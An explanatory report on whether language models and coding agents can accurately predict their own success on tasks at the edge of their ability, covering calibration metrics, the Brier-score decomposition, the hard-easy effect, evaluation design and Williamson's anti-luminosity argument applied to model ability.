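# How Accurately Language Models Predict Their Own Success on Tasks at the Limit of Their Ability

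## What does it mean for a model to predict its own success?

A language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a question or instruction. People now give these programs tasks they may fail, from exam questions to repairs in large bodies of code, and can ask the model beforehand how likely it is to succeed. The model will usually answer with a number. Since at least 2022, researchers have compared these predictions with the models' actual results. The findings matter to anyone deciding whether to give a model a task or how closely to check its work.

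Many of the experiments use agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is ordinary software that lets the model call tools such as a file editor or a command line and returns the results to it. This exchange repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. One attempt can take dozens of steps, and its full record is called a trajectory.

### Why the same model solves a task once and then fails it

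For each token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely candidates; at temperature 0 it should always choose the most likely one. Some variation remains even then, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which candidate is most likely when the probabilities are close.

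In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. They ran each of their agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests to check each fix, for 60,000 attempts in all. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. One agent, built on the open coding model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. So for a task picked at random, there was about a 37 percent chance that some of the five attempts would succeed and others would fail.

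A model's *success chance* on a task is the probability that it solves the task on a fresh attempt. Experimenters can't observe this directly, so they estimate it with the *pass rate*, the share of repeated attempts that succeed. With only five attempts, a task with a 50 percent success chance will still have a pass rate of 0 or 100 percent about one time in sixteen. The success chance also depends on the scaffold, the settings and the budget, so "Can this model do it?" has no definite answer until these are fixed. In a plainer scaffold, for example, DeepSWE-preview's *overall success rate*, the share of all tasks in the set that it solved, was 31.4 percent at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

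### The capability frontier

A model's *capability frontier* is the set of tasks between those it solves practically every time and those it practically never solves. This differs from the industry term "frontier model", which refers to the most capable systems. Frontiers vary between models, so a task well inside one model's frontier can be far outside another's.

Any cut-off for "practically every time" is a matter of choice. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) studied how five open models go wrong on Boolean satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a whole formula true. They counted a level of complexity as part of a model's frontier if the model answered between 30 and 90 percent of the problems at that level correctly, which gave them enough successes and failures to compare. They call this band "ad hoc", since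 they chose it only for their study. Qwen3-14B scored above the band at every level they tried, while Llama3-8B scored below it at the harder levels.

Their band applies to levels, though, and a model can score 50 percent on a level either by having an even chance on every problem or by being certain to solve half of them and certain to fail the rest. The level contains frontier tasks in the strict sense only where the model's success on individual problems is uncertain.

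The same ambiguity affects a widely quoted measure of what models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that "half the time" is an average over dissimilar tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even where the average success rate was near one half, most of the tasks were not on GPT-5's frontier.

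The share of frontier tasks, which a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, varies widely between test sets. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks. Astra earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and only some of the time on the other two. *AgentLens* (2026) chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, because it was expected to be inconsistent, and ran it five times on each of 32 test points. GLM-5.1 passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on 16. The GLM-5.1 data therefore has many cases for studying behaviour at the frontier, while the Astra data has almost none.

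### Before, during and after the work

A model can estimate its chance of success at three moments, with different information at each. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from all three on the same 100 software tasks.

*Before* the attempt, their estimating agent received the task description and could browse the code, but could not run or change anything. Other researchers give the model less information. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, the model saw only the instruction, and the researchers averaged five separate estimates. The model's estimate at this point is its *in-advance confidence*, which can be based on anything from one paragraph to a whole code base.

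*During* the attempt, the estimate can also draw on what has happened so far. Kaddour and colleagues asked for it when a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked after every tool call. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole episode ends in success, given the history up to the current step. It uses this target rather than the correctness of the current step because a long task usually has many valid routes, and a step that looks like a detour may be fine.

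After the attempt, the model can inspect the finished work and state its *after-the-fact confidence*, its estimate of the probability that the work is correct. Barkan and colleagues asked the model to reflect on the answer it had just submitted. Kaddour and colleagues gave the task and the proposed code change to a fresh agent built on the same model, which could explore the changed code but not see the test results.

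Kaddour and colleagues' estimator is a separate copy of the model, so "predicting its own success" means predicting how an agent built on the same model will do. This is looser than the everyday sense of judging oneself, but the advantage is that any difference between the three estimates comes from the information and the prompt, not from differences in ability.

The best estimate of success also changes once the model has attempted the task. If the model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, then 50 percent is the best possible estimate before the attempt. Afterward, the work is either correct or incorrect, and a good enough inspector would give an estimate close to 0 or 100 percent. More information should make the model's later estimates better, but whether it does has to be tested.

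On short tasks, it is hard to isolate the estimate a model makes before attempting the task. Many recent models are reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of intermediate working, often hidden from the user, before replying. If asked how likely it is to write a certain short Python function correctly, such a model can write the function in its working, check it, and then report a probability. That probability reflects its confidence in a draft it has already written. Barkan and colleagues dealt with this on their 1,140 single-step Python tasks by setting the reasoning budget to zero. Their single-step results therefore describe reasoning models with the reasoning switched off, which is not how most people would use them on a hard problem. They left reasoning on for longer agentic tasks, where a model cannot so easily complete the task before giving its estimate because it has not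 yet read the files or seen any command's output.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model is given ten tasks. Before attempting them, it gives itself a 90 percent chance of solving each of tasks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and a 60 percent chance of solving each of the other five. It then solves tasks 1 to 4 and fails the rest, for an overall success rate of 40 percent.

*Overconfidence* is the mean stated probability minus the overall success rate. The mean is 75 percent and the success rate is 40 percent, so the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

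*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match its success rates on the tasks given those probabilities. Of the five tasks it rated at 90 percent, the model solved three (60 percent), a gap of 30 points. Of the five it rated at 60 percent, it solved one (20 percent), a gap of 40 points. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Here it is 35 points, which papers usually write as 0.35. Stated probabilities vary more in real data, so researchers first sort them into bins, often ten.

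*Discrimination* is how well the stated probabilities rank solved tasks above failed ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. For example, four solved and six failed tasks make 24 pairs. If the solved task has the higher probability in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the failed task has the higher probability in 2, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

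Many papers also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. It combines calibration and discrimination, along with some unavoidable randomness in the outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50 percent scores 0.25.

The table scores the same ten outcomes against the model's forecast and three others.

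| Forecast | Mean stated | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on tasks 1, 2, 3, 5, 6; 60% on the rest | 75% | +35 points | 35 points | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 40% on every task | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on tasks 1–4; 85% on tasks 5–10 | 89% | +49 points | 53 points | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 70% on tasks 1, 5, 6, 7, 8; 10% on the rest | 40% | 0 | 50 points | 0.29 | 0.45 |

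The flat 40 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score of the four, but it is useless for choosing which task to delegate. The forecast of 95 and 85 percent is badly calibrated, since it gave 85 percent to six tasks that all failed, but it ranks the tasks perfectly. Someone who had learned from experience to trust this model only above 90 percent would make no mistakes on these ten tasks. Past results can be used to correct forecasts that run too high, by replacing each stated value with the success rate observed at that value. They can't repair a bad ranking in the same way, because a correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

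In the last row, overconfidence is zero only because large errors in both directions cancel. ECE has the opposite limitation, since it gives the size of the errors but not their direction. For that reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overconfidence as a separate measure. In practice, ten tasks are far too few to estimate any of these figures. A model that states 50 percent on ten tasks, and has an even chance on each, will solve exactly five only about a quarter of the time, so its measured ECE will usually be above zero by chance.

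### The 2022 experiments on what models know

Much of this approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They used four sizes of model, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the values set during training). These were mostly plain text predictors that had not been further trained as assistants. On multiple-choice questions, one can read such a model's confidence directly from the probability it puts on each answer letter. The largest models were well calibrated when they could see lettered options.

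For questions with free-form answers, the researchers defined two quantities. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. To measure it, they had the model answer a question, showed it that answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, a word-prediction test called Lambada, school maths problems and short Python functions. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed around 50 percent. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50 percent were far more often correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one also helped, though less on the maths problems and the code.

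P(IK), for "probability that I know", is the in-advance counterpart. It is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. To train the model to predict this, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and took the share that were right, which is the pass rate, as the true value. A question with 20 right answers out of 30 went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The researchers added a small extra output to the model, called a value head, and trained the model and the head together to predict these labels from the question alone. The head gives its prediction at the last token of the question, so the model cannot write a draft answer first.

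A high P(IK) does not necessarily imply knowledge in any rich sense. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it names integers in that range at random, an example the paper credits to the researcher Owain Evans. P(IK) tracks the chance of success, which depends on what is in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the largest model's P(IK) was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

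On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The head trained only on trivia did much worse on other kinds of task. Its AUROC was 0.687 on Python functions, 0.624 on the maths problems and 0.606 on Lambada. On Lambada it almost always gave low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50 percent prediction would get. On arithmetic, as in the third row of the table above, its ranking was excellent (AUROC 0.928) but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194, which fell to 0.042 once the training data included arithmetic. Training on all the task types except the maths problems raised AUROC on those problems to 0.752 and improved calibration there, but the remaining errors went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so a user with a new kind of task could not have known whether to adjust the predictions up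 or down.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at a model trained further as an assistant using people's ratings of its replies. It seemed badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem. They cautioned that more intensive training of this kind might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. This concern matters now because nearly every model in public use has had a great deal of such training.

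Researchers have since moved from asking models whether they can recall a fact to asking whether they can complete a task. Kaddour and colleagues rename the quantity P(IS), "probability that I succeed", and ask models to estimate it for software repairs that span several files and can take an agent 15 minutes.

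## How can one measure whether predictions get worse near the capability frontier?

If tasks are grouped by how often the model solves them, its predictions will nearly always have the worst Brier score in the middle group, even if it states its exact success chance on every task. A worse score there is therefore not enough to show that the model's predictions get worse near the frontier. AUROC and overconfidence have their own problems when measured on a narrow band of tasks, and so does sorting tasks by solve rate.

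### The part of the Brier score that no forecast can remove

Suppose a model states a probability q on a task where its success chance is p. With probability p it succeeds, and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it fails, and the squared error is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the *excess error*, the squared distance between the stated probability and the true success chance, which is zero when the forecast is exact. The second term depends only on how uncertain the outcome is, so no forecast made before the attempt can reduce it. It ranges from zero, when success or failure is certain, to a maximum of 0.25, when p is 0.5.

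The table gives the expected Brier score, with the excess error in brackets, for four forecasters on an easy task, one with even odds of success and a nearly hopeless one.

| Forecast | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact success chance | 0.0475 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.0475 (0) |
| Always 0.75 | 0.0875 (0.04) | 0.3125 (0.0625) | 0.5375 (0.49) |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0475 (0) | 0.4525 (0.2025) | 0.0475 (0) |
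| Always 0.5 | 0.25 (0.2025) | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0.2025) |

The exact forecaster's Brier score is about five times worse at the frontier than on either side of it, even though its stated probabilities are correct everywhere. The model that always states 75 percent is weakest on the hopeless task, where its excess error is about eight times as large as on the even task.

One pattern to look for in the excess error is a hump, with large errors on frontier tasks and small ones on both easier and harder tasks. This would mean that the model cannot tell where its ability ends. The third forecaster has this pattern, because it recognises the easy task and the hopeless one but mistakes the one with even odds for easy. The other pattern is a steady rise with difficulty, which occurs if a model's stated probabilities stay high whatever the task. This would mean that the model is too optimistic in general,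 not just at the frontier.

The last row shows that a model can have low excess error at the frontier without knowing anything about its own ability, since a model that states 50 percent on everything is exactly right about tasks it has an even chance of solving. A hump at the frontier is also hard to detect on this scale, because excess error can never exceed 0.25 at p = 0.5 but can reach 0.90 at p = 0.05. It therefore helps to report the average signed error (stated probability minus success chance) alongside the squared error, and to check whether a constant forecast would have done as well.

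Excess error is a stricter standard than calibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the example of a constant forecast of 0.5 when the true chance of success is 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half. Half of all cases succeed, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, yet it is 40 percentage points off in every case, an excess error of 0.16. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this error the grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same probability to cases with different chances. Averaged over many cases, excess error is the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. In an example with three possible outcomes in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a total Brier score of 0.71 splits into 0.19 of calibration loss, 0.07 of grouping loss and 0.45 from unavoidable chance. Correcting forecasts against past results can remove only the calibration loss.

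A study that defines the frontier by the average score on a difficulty level, as Sourav and Balwani's does, can miss large errors on individual problems. If the model always solves half the problems in a level and always fails the other half, then stating 50 percent on all of them will make it look well calibrated at that level, although each forecast is 50 percentage points away from the model's true success rate on that problem.

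### Pass rates from a few attempts

Calculating excess error requires the model's chance of success on a task, which the pass rate only estimates. With k independent attempts, the standard error of that estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the chance of success. For a task with a 50 percent chance of success, five attempts give a standard error of 0.22, so one success and four successes are both ordinary results. A hundred attempts reduce it to 0.05. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) calculates that estimating the success chance of such a task to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 attempts.

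Noise in the pass rate also raises a forecast's expected squared error by p(1 − p)/k when the pass rate is used in place of p. With five attempts, the increase is 0.05 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0095 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, so even a forecaster that predicts p exactly appears to do worst near p = 0.5.

Yang and colleagues correct the squared distance by subtracting r(1 − r)/(k − 1), where r is the pass rate over k attempts, which gives an estimate that is right on average. They point out that the correction doesn't change which forecasting method does best on the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from each method's score. But the amount differs between bands of tasks and is largest at the frontier, so skipping the correction could change the result when comparing bands. The correction needs at least two attempts per task, because one attempt isn't enough to tell a bad forecast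 from bad luck.

### AUROC inside a narrow band

AUROC avoids the Brier score's problem with unavoidable chance, but it can give an exact forecaster the same score as one who knows nothing. If every task in a set has p = 0.5, the exact forecaster predicts 50 percent each time. Every pair of a solved task and a failed one is then a tie, so both forecasters get an AUROC of 0.5.

An exact forecaster's expected AUROC falls gradually as the tasks' success chances get closer together. If half the tasks have a success chance of 0.95 and half 0.05, it is 0.95. If the two halves are at 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.60. The forecasts are exact in both cases, but in the second, the solved and failed tasks differ little in anything one could have known beforehand. Statisticians call this range restriction. A low AUROC on tasks near a model's frontier is therefore no evidence of poor self-knowledge unless one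 also knows what an exact forecaster would have scored on the same tasks.

AUROC is also hard to compare between test sets. On a set that mixes trivial tasks with impossible ones, any model that can tell the two apart will get a high AUROC, even if it can't predict which of the tasks in between it will solve.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have argued for decades over a version of this problem in people. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75 percent right, and underconfident on easier sets. This became known as the hard-easy effect. Others attributed it to flaws in human reasoning, such as a tendency to search memory for evidence that supports the answer already chosen.

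At least some of the apparent miscalibration comes from how researchers sort noisy data. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started with two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Researchers who sorted judgements by objective probability had generally found people too cautious, while those who sorted by stated probability tended to find them overconfident. Random error in the judgements can produce both results from the same data through regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly related and researchers sort by one, the other will on average be less extreme.

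The same thing happens when someone sorts a model's tasks by a noisy pass rate. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of 320 tasks and correctly predicts 50 percent for each. After five attempts at every task, about 60 tasks will have at most one success. Their average pass rate will be 17 percent, so the model will look overconfident by 33 points on these "hard" tasks. About 60 others will have four or five successes and an average pass rate of 83 percent, so the model will look underconfident by 33 points on these "easy" tasks. Adding more tasks wouldn't shrink these gaps.

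Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, estimated how much of the human effect remains after correcting for two such problems. First, accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, so a lucky run of right answers makes a set of questions look easier and the person look less confident than they should be. Second, the confidence scale has ends, and near them errors can go in only one direction. In 17 samples from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. With both corrections, it fell by only 2 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

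Overconfidence also depended on how the questions were chosen. In 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, people were overconfident by 1 point on average. In 95 samples that experimenters had chosen in other ways, they were overconfident by 9 points. Mean confidence was 73 percent in both groups. Test sets for language models are almost never random samples of this kind, and builders often choose tasks because current models fail them. This could make a model look more overconfident than it would be on typical tasks.

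In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle derived when the effect must appear. His model assumes that people start from the correct probability p for each question and add random error when they report it. The effect then appears across tests whenever the variance of that error is smaller than the average of p(1 − p), which is also the unavoidable part of the Brier score. Estimates of the variance from real experiments run from 0.015 to 0.03, while p(1 − p) averages 0.167 if success chances are spread evenly. A judge who always states the exact probability therefore shows the effect, and so does a student who clicks through the experiment without reading the questions. Merkle concludes that we can't tell how good a judge is from the presence of the effect.

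His derivation assumes that the tests draw their questions from the same pool and differ in difficulty only by chance. If some tests really are harder, and each has many questions, an exact judge's confidence will follow the difficulty and the hard-easy effect will shrink. So the argument does not show that every such effect is an illusion. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to regression seem to mean something quite different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) still describe people's tendency to overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones as an experimental finding.

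Researchers can avoid the dispute by setting the difficulty independently of the results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* does this with a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Actuarial tables give the true probability for each guess, so luck in the outcomes cannot explain a gap between the stated and true probabilities. The models were still overconfident with a margin of one year and underconfident with a margin of 20 years. Their stated probabilities averaged 34.2 percent against a true 9.6 percent at the one-year margin, and 80.5 percent against 92.0 percent at the 20-year margin.

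The paper's explanation is that a model's confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty. This is still a kind of regression to the mean, but the noise is in the forecasts themselves. If a model's forecasts are too high on hopeless tasks because they are noisy and cannot go below zero, they still mislead anyone who relies on them. Noise in the experimenter's pass rates misleads only the experimenter, and a good design should remove it without removing the model's real errors. However, LifeEval is about mortality statistics, while a coding agent's chance of success depends on its own abilities, for which no table exists.

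### Forecasting one answer or the model's success chance

Yang and colleagues give the fullest treatment of predicting a language model's chance of success. They distinguish *response calibration*, which compares a stated probability with whether one particular answer was correct, from *capability calibration*, which compares it with the model's chance of answering the question correctly. They measure capability calibration by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the chance of success, which is the excess error.

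A forecast can target either whether one particular answer will be correct or the model's chance p of answering the question correctly. The ideal forecast for a particular answer is 1 or 0, the same as an ideal judgement made after the fact. The ideal forecast for the success chance is p, so the two differ unless the model always succeeds or always fails on the question.

The theorem does not imply that a model should forecast 0 or 1 before it answers, because an ideal forecast of 0 or 1 requires seeing the answer. For a forecast made beforehand, the expected error against a single outcome exceeds the excess error by p(1 − p), whatever the forecast is. Stating p is therefore best under both measures, and scoring against single answers only makes the comparison noisier.

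Yang and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. For each of 21 combinations of model and question set, they simulated 100,000 rounds of picking the best of three forecasting methods from one answer per question. In six combinations, the pick sometimes differed from the one based on 100 answers per question. For the largest of their three models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it differed in more than 5 percent of rounds on only two of the seven question sets (12.3 and 6.0 percent). So one attempt per question is usually enough to choose between methods on the same questions, but not to compare the frontier with other tasks, because p(1 − p) is not the same for both.

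In their main experiment, they estimated each model's chance of success on a test question from 100 of its answers. They used gpt-oss-20b and two smaller open models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B (with reasoning switched off). The questions covered facts, mathematics and general exams. One prediction method was to ask the model for its probability of success. Another was to train a probe, a small linear model that predicts the chance of success from the language model's internal activations as it reads the question.

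The results varied between models. When asked for a probability, gpt-oss-20b had a mean excess error of 0.019 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of which it solves 96 percent, and 0.189 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it solves 4 percent. Qwen3-8B did worse than random numbers on SimpleQA (0.467 against 0.311) and on AIME, a hard mathematics competition (0.409 against 0.280). The probes beat random numbers on every set when trained on questions of the same kind.

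Correcting Qwen3-8B's SimpleQA forecasts against training results cut their error from 0.467 to 0.027, but the rank correlation between its forecasts and the pass rates only rose from 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. The model solves 3 percent of these questions, so forecasting 3 percent for every question already gives a very small error. A low excess error in a band of tasks the model almost always fails is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

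In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how well the forecasts predict success over repeated attempts. If a model has a success chance p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They put different forecasts of p into this formula and compared the results with what happened. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, using the outcome of a single answer as the forecast gave a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. The probe's error fell from 0.047 for one attempt to 0.013 for 64. The single outcome does badly because one failure produces a forecast of zero for any number of attempts, even though a question with p = 0.3 is almost certain to be solved within 16. Using the measured pass rates gave errors close to zero, almost by construction.

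The average single-answer error also estimates how much unavoidable chance a question set contains, because the expected squared distance between the outcome of one attempt and p is p(1 − p). For gpt-oss-20b on AIME, the average was 0.107. The model's overall success rate there was 69 percent, and if it had a 69 percent chance on every question, the figure would be 0.214. About half the apparent uncertainty therefore comes from mixing questions the model nearly always solves with questions it nearly always fails.

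Yang and colleagues report average errors by question set rather than by range of success chance, so their averages cannot show whether the excess error peaks at intermediate chances of success. Their data include 100 answers to every question and could be used to check this.

### A design that would answer the question

An experimenter would first fix the scaffold, settings and budget, then collect the model's forecast for each task before any attempt. If the model gives different forecasts for the same task, the experimenter should report whether the score is for a single forecast or an average of several.

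The evaluator then runs many attempts at each task and divides them at random into two halves. The pass rate in the first half determines the task's band, and the second half is used only for scoring. In the example of 320 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, those with at most one success in the first five attempts would succeed about half the time in the next five, so the apparent overconfidence of 33 points would disappear. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data.

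Even when the attempts are split, tasks can be sorted into the wrong band. A task with a 90 percent success chance will fail at least once in five sorting attempts 41 percent of the time, which puts it in a band of 20 to 80 percent. With 20 sorting attempts, it lands in that band 13 percent of the time. Misplaced tasks blur the differences between bands, so a study with few sorting attempts may miss a real hump.

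For each band, the experimenter would report the corrected excess error, the average signed error and the number of tasks, alongside the scores of a forecaster that always predicts the overall success rate. Rankings would be compared only across the whole set, because success chances within a band vary too little for a ranking to be meaningful. The experimenter would also check the band with the lowest success rate by hand, because a faulty test that rejects correct work would put a task there and make a sound forecast look overconfident.

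The corrected error is right on average with as few as two scoring attempts per task, and its remaining noise averages out over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected ten attempts per task from coding agents, which is enough to use five for sorting the tasks and five for scoring the forecasts. The only addition needed would be a forecast from the same agent for each task.

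## Why might a model be unable to know exactly where its ability ends?

With enough attempts, an evaluator can estimate which tasks a model solves at least half the time, but the model usually has to judge without those attempts. If an argument in the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) holds, then for some tasks close to the one-half mark, the model cannot know whether it would succeed at least half the time, however carefully it considers the question. Williamson wrote about people and their feelings, but the argument also applies to ability, where the best-known objection to it loses its force.

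### Williamson's argument about feeling cold

Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Roughly, someone is in a position to know something if attending carefully to the question would be enough for them to know it. Having hands is not luminous, since someone blind and paralysed might have hands and be unable to tell. Williamson argues that hardly any condition is luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing, and that even being in pain and feeling cold are not, though they seem to be.

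His example is a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, divides the morning into milliseconds and lays out four claims that cannot all be true:

1. *Luminosity.* If she feels cold at one moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
2. *Margin for error.* If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
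3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and by the margin premise she still feels cold one millisecond later. Repeating these two steps for each millisecond leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim. The third and fourth claims describe the morning, so either luminosity or the margin premise is false. Williamson keeps the margin premise and rejects luminosity.

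The argument resembles the heap paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so a single grain should still be a heap. But the margin premise is weaker than the claim about grains. There can still be a last moment at which she feels cold, and the premise implies only that she can't know at that moment that she feels cold.

### The same argument about ability

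Philosophers have applied the argument to more than feelings. Piñeros Glasscock's *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2020) uses it against the view that people who act intentionally must know what they are doing. Beddor and Pavese's *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* replies with a version of that view that does not depend on luminosity.

Suppose a language model faces 901 tasks, numbered 0 to 900. Its chance of success is 95 percent on task 0 and falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each task, to 5 percent on task 900. If we count the model as *able* to do a task when its chance of success is at least 50 percent, it is able to do tasks 0 through 450 and none of the rest. Its chance is exactly 50 percent on task 450 and 49.9 percent on task 451.

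Here, a model knows whether it is able to do a task if it answers yes or no correctly when asked, and not by luck. This definition leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense. Luminosity is the claim that if the model is able to do a task, it can know that it is. The margin premise is that if the model knows it is able to do one task, it is able to do the next. Applied repeatedly from task 0, these two claims imply that the model is able to do task 900, which it solves one time in twenty.

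Because the cut-off is exact, the contradiction follows in one step. If luminosity holds, the model knows that it can do task 450. The margin premise then implies that it can do task 451, which it can't. So if the margin premise is true, there is at least one task that the model can do, in the defined sense, without being in a position to know it.

If a model's ability were luminous, the model could recognise the tasks it can do, but a person choosing tasks for it would also want it to recognise those it cannot. The claim that a model knows *whether* it is able is stronger and harder to defend. In *Anti-luminosity* (2009), Ramachandran rejects Williamson's argument about feeling cold but still offers what he calls a simple refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold.

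### Why knowledge would need a margin for error

The argument for the margin premise starts from the idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing a film of rain. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped.

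Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that safety in this sense does not imply the margin premise on its own. Suppose the model says yes to task 450 and no to task 451, and both answers are correct. Then it has no false belief nearby to make its yes unsafe. The premise would follow if we also assumed that a model that says yes to one task always says yes to the next, but then the model would say yes to all 901 tasks.

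Srinivasan fills this gap with a weaker assumption about how beliefs vary. Someone who believes there are a lot of marbles in a jar of 1,000 will be at least somewhat disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999 seen in the same light. Similarly, a person who believes she feels cold at one moment could easily have believed it a moment later, even if she in fact stopped believing it exactly when she stopped feeling cold. If she no longer felt cold at that later moment, the possible mistake is enough to make her earlier belief unsafe.

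She presents this as an empirical claim about "creatures like us", so it needs checking for language models. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, makes a similar point about whether an AI agent should give up a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. One argument that it should assumes something about which dispositions humans can have. Agolli argues that this assumption can fail for artificial agents, because the part of a system that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use information about its errors that the part judging the conclusion cannot use.

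One can measure a language model's disposition to answer yes. For example, it might answer yes with a probability of 52 percent on task 450 and 51.9 percent on task 451. The argument would not apply to the model unless this probability fell from close to 100 percent on the first task to close to zero on the second.

A model's prediction of whether it will succeed can change suddenly from one task to the next. For example, a programmer could add a rule that the model answers yes whenever its internal estimate of its chance of success is at least 0.5. But the answer would then change where the estimate crosses 0.5, which may not be where the actual chance does. Random changes do not show where the limit is either. *KnowRL* (2025), which describes a method for training models to recognise their limits, notes that models are very inconsistent about where they place those limits. Such a model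 may say yes to one task and no to the next, but it could as easily have done the reverse.

The limit also applies to an outside evaluator who runs the model repeatedly and answers yes if the pass rate exceeds one half. For a task with a success chance of 50.1 percent, the evaluator would need about 680,000 attempts to be right 95 percent of the time. More information narrows the margin, but Williamson's argument does not establish how wide it is for any particular judge. It could be half a percentage point or thirty.

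### Objections that rest on a link between the fact and the belief

Berker's main objection is that Williamson assumes something his opponents deny. Many philosophers who think feelings are luminous also think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold depend on each other. If a person who has thought carefully enough believes that she feels cold only when she does, she cannot wrongly believe it in any nearby case. The disposition that Srinivasan describes would then be impossible, and the margin premise would lose its support.

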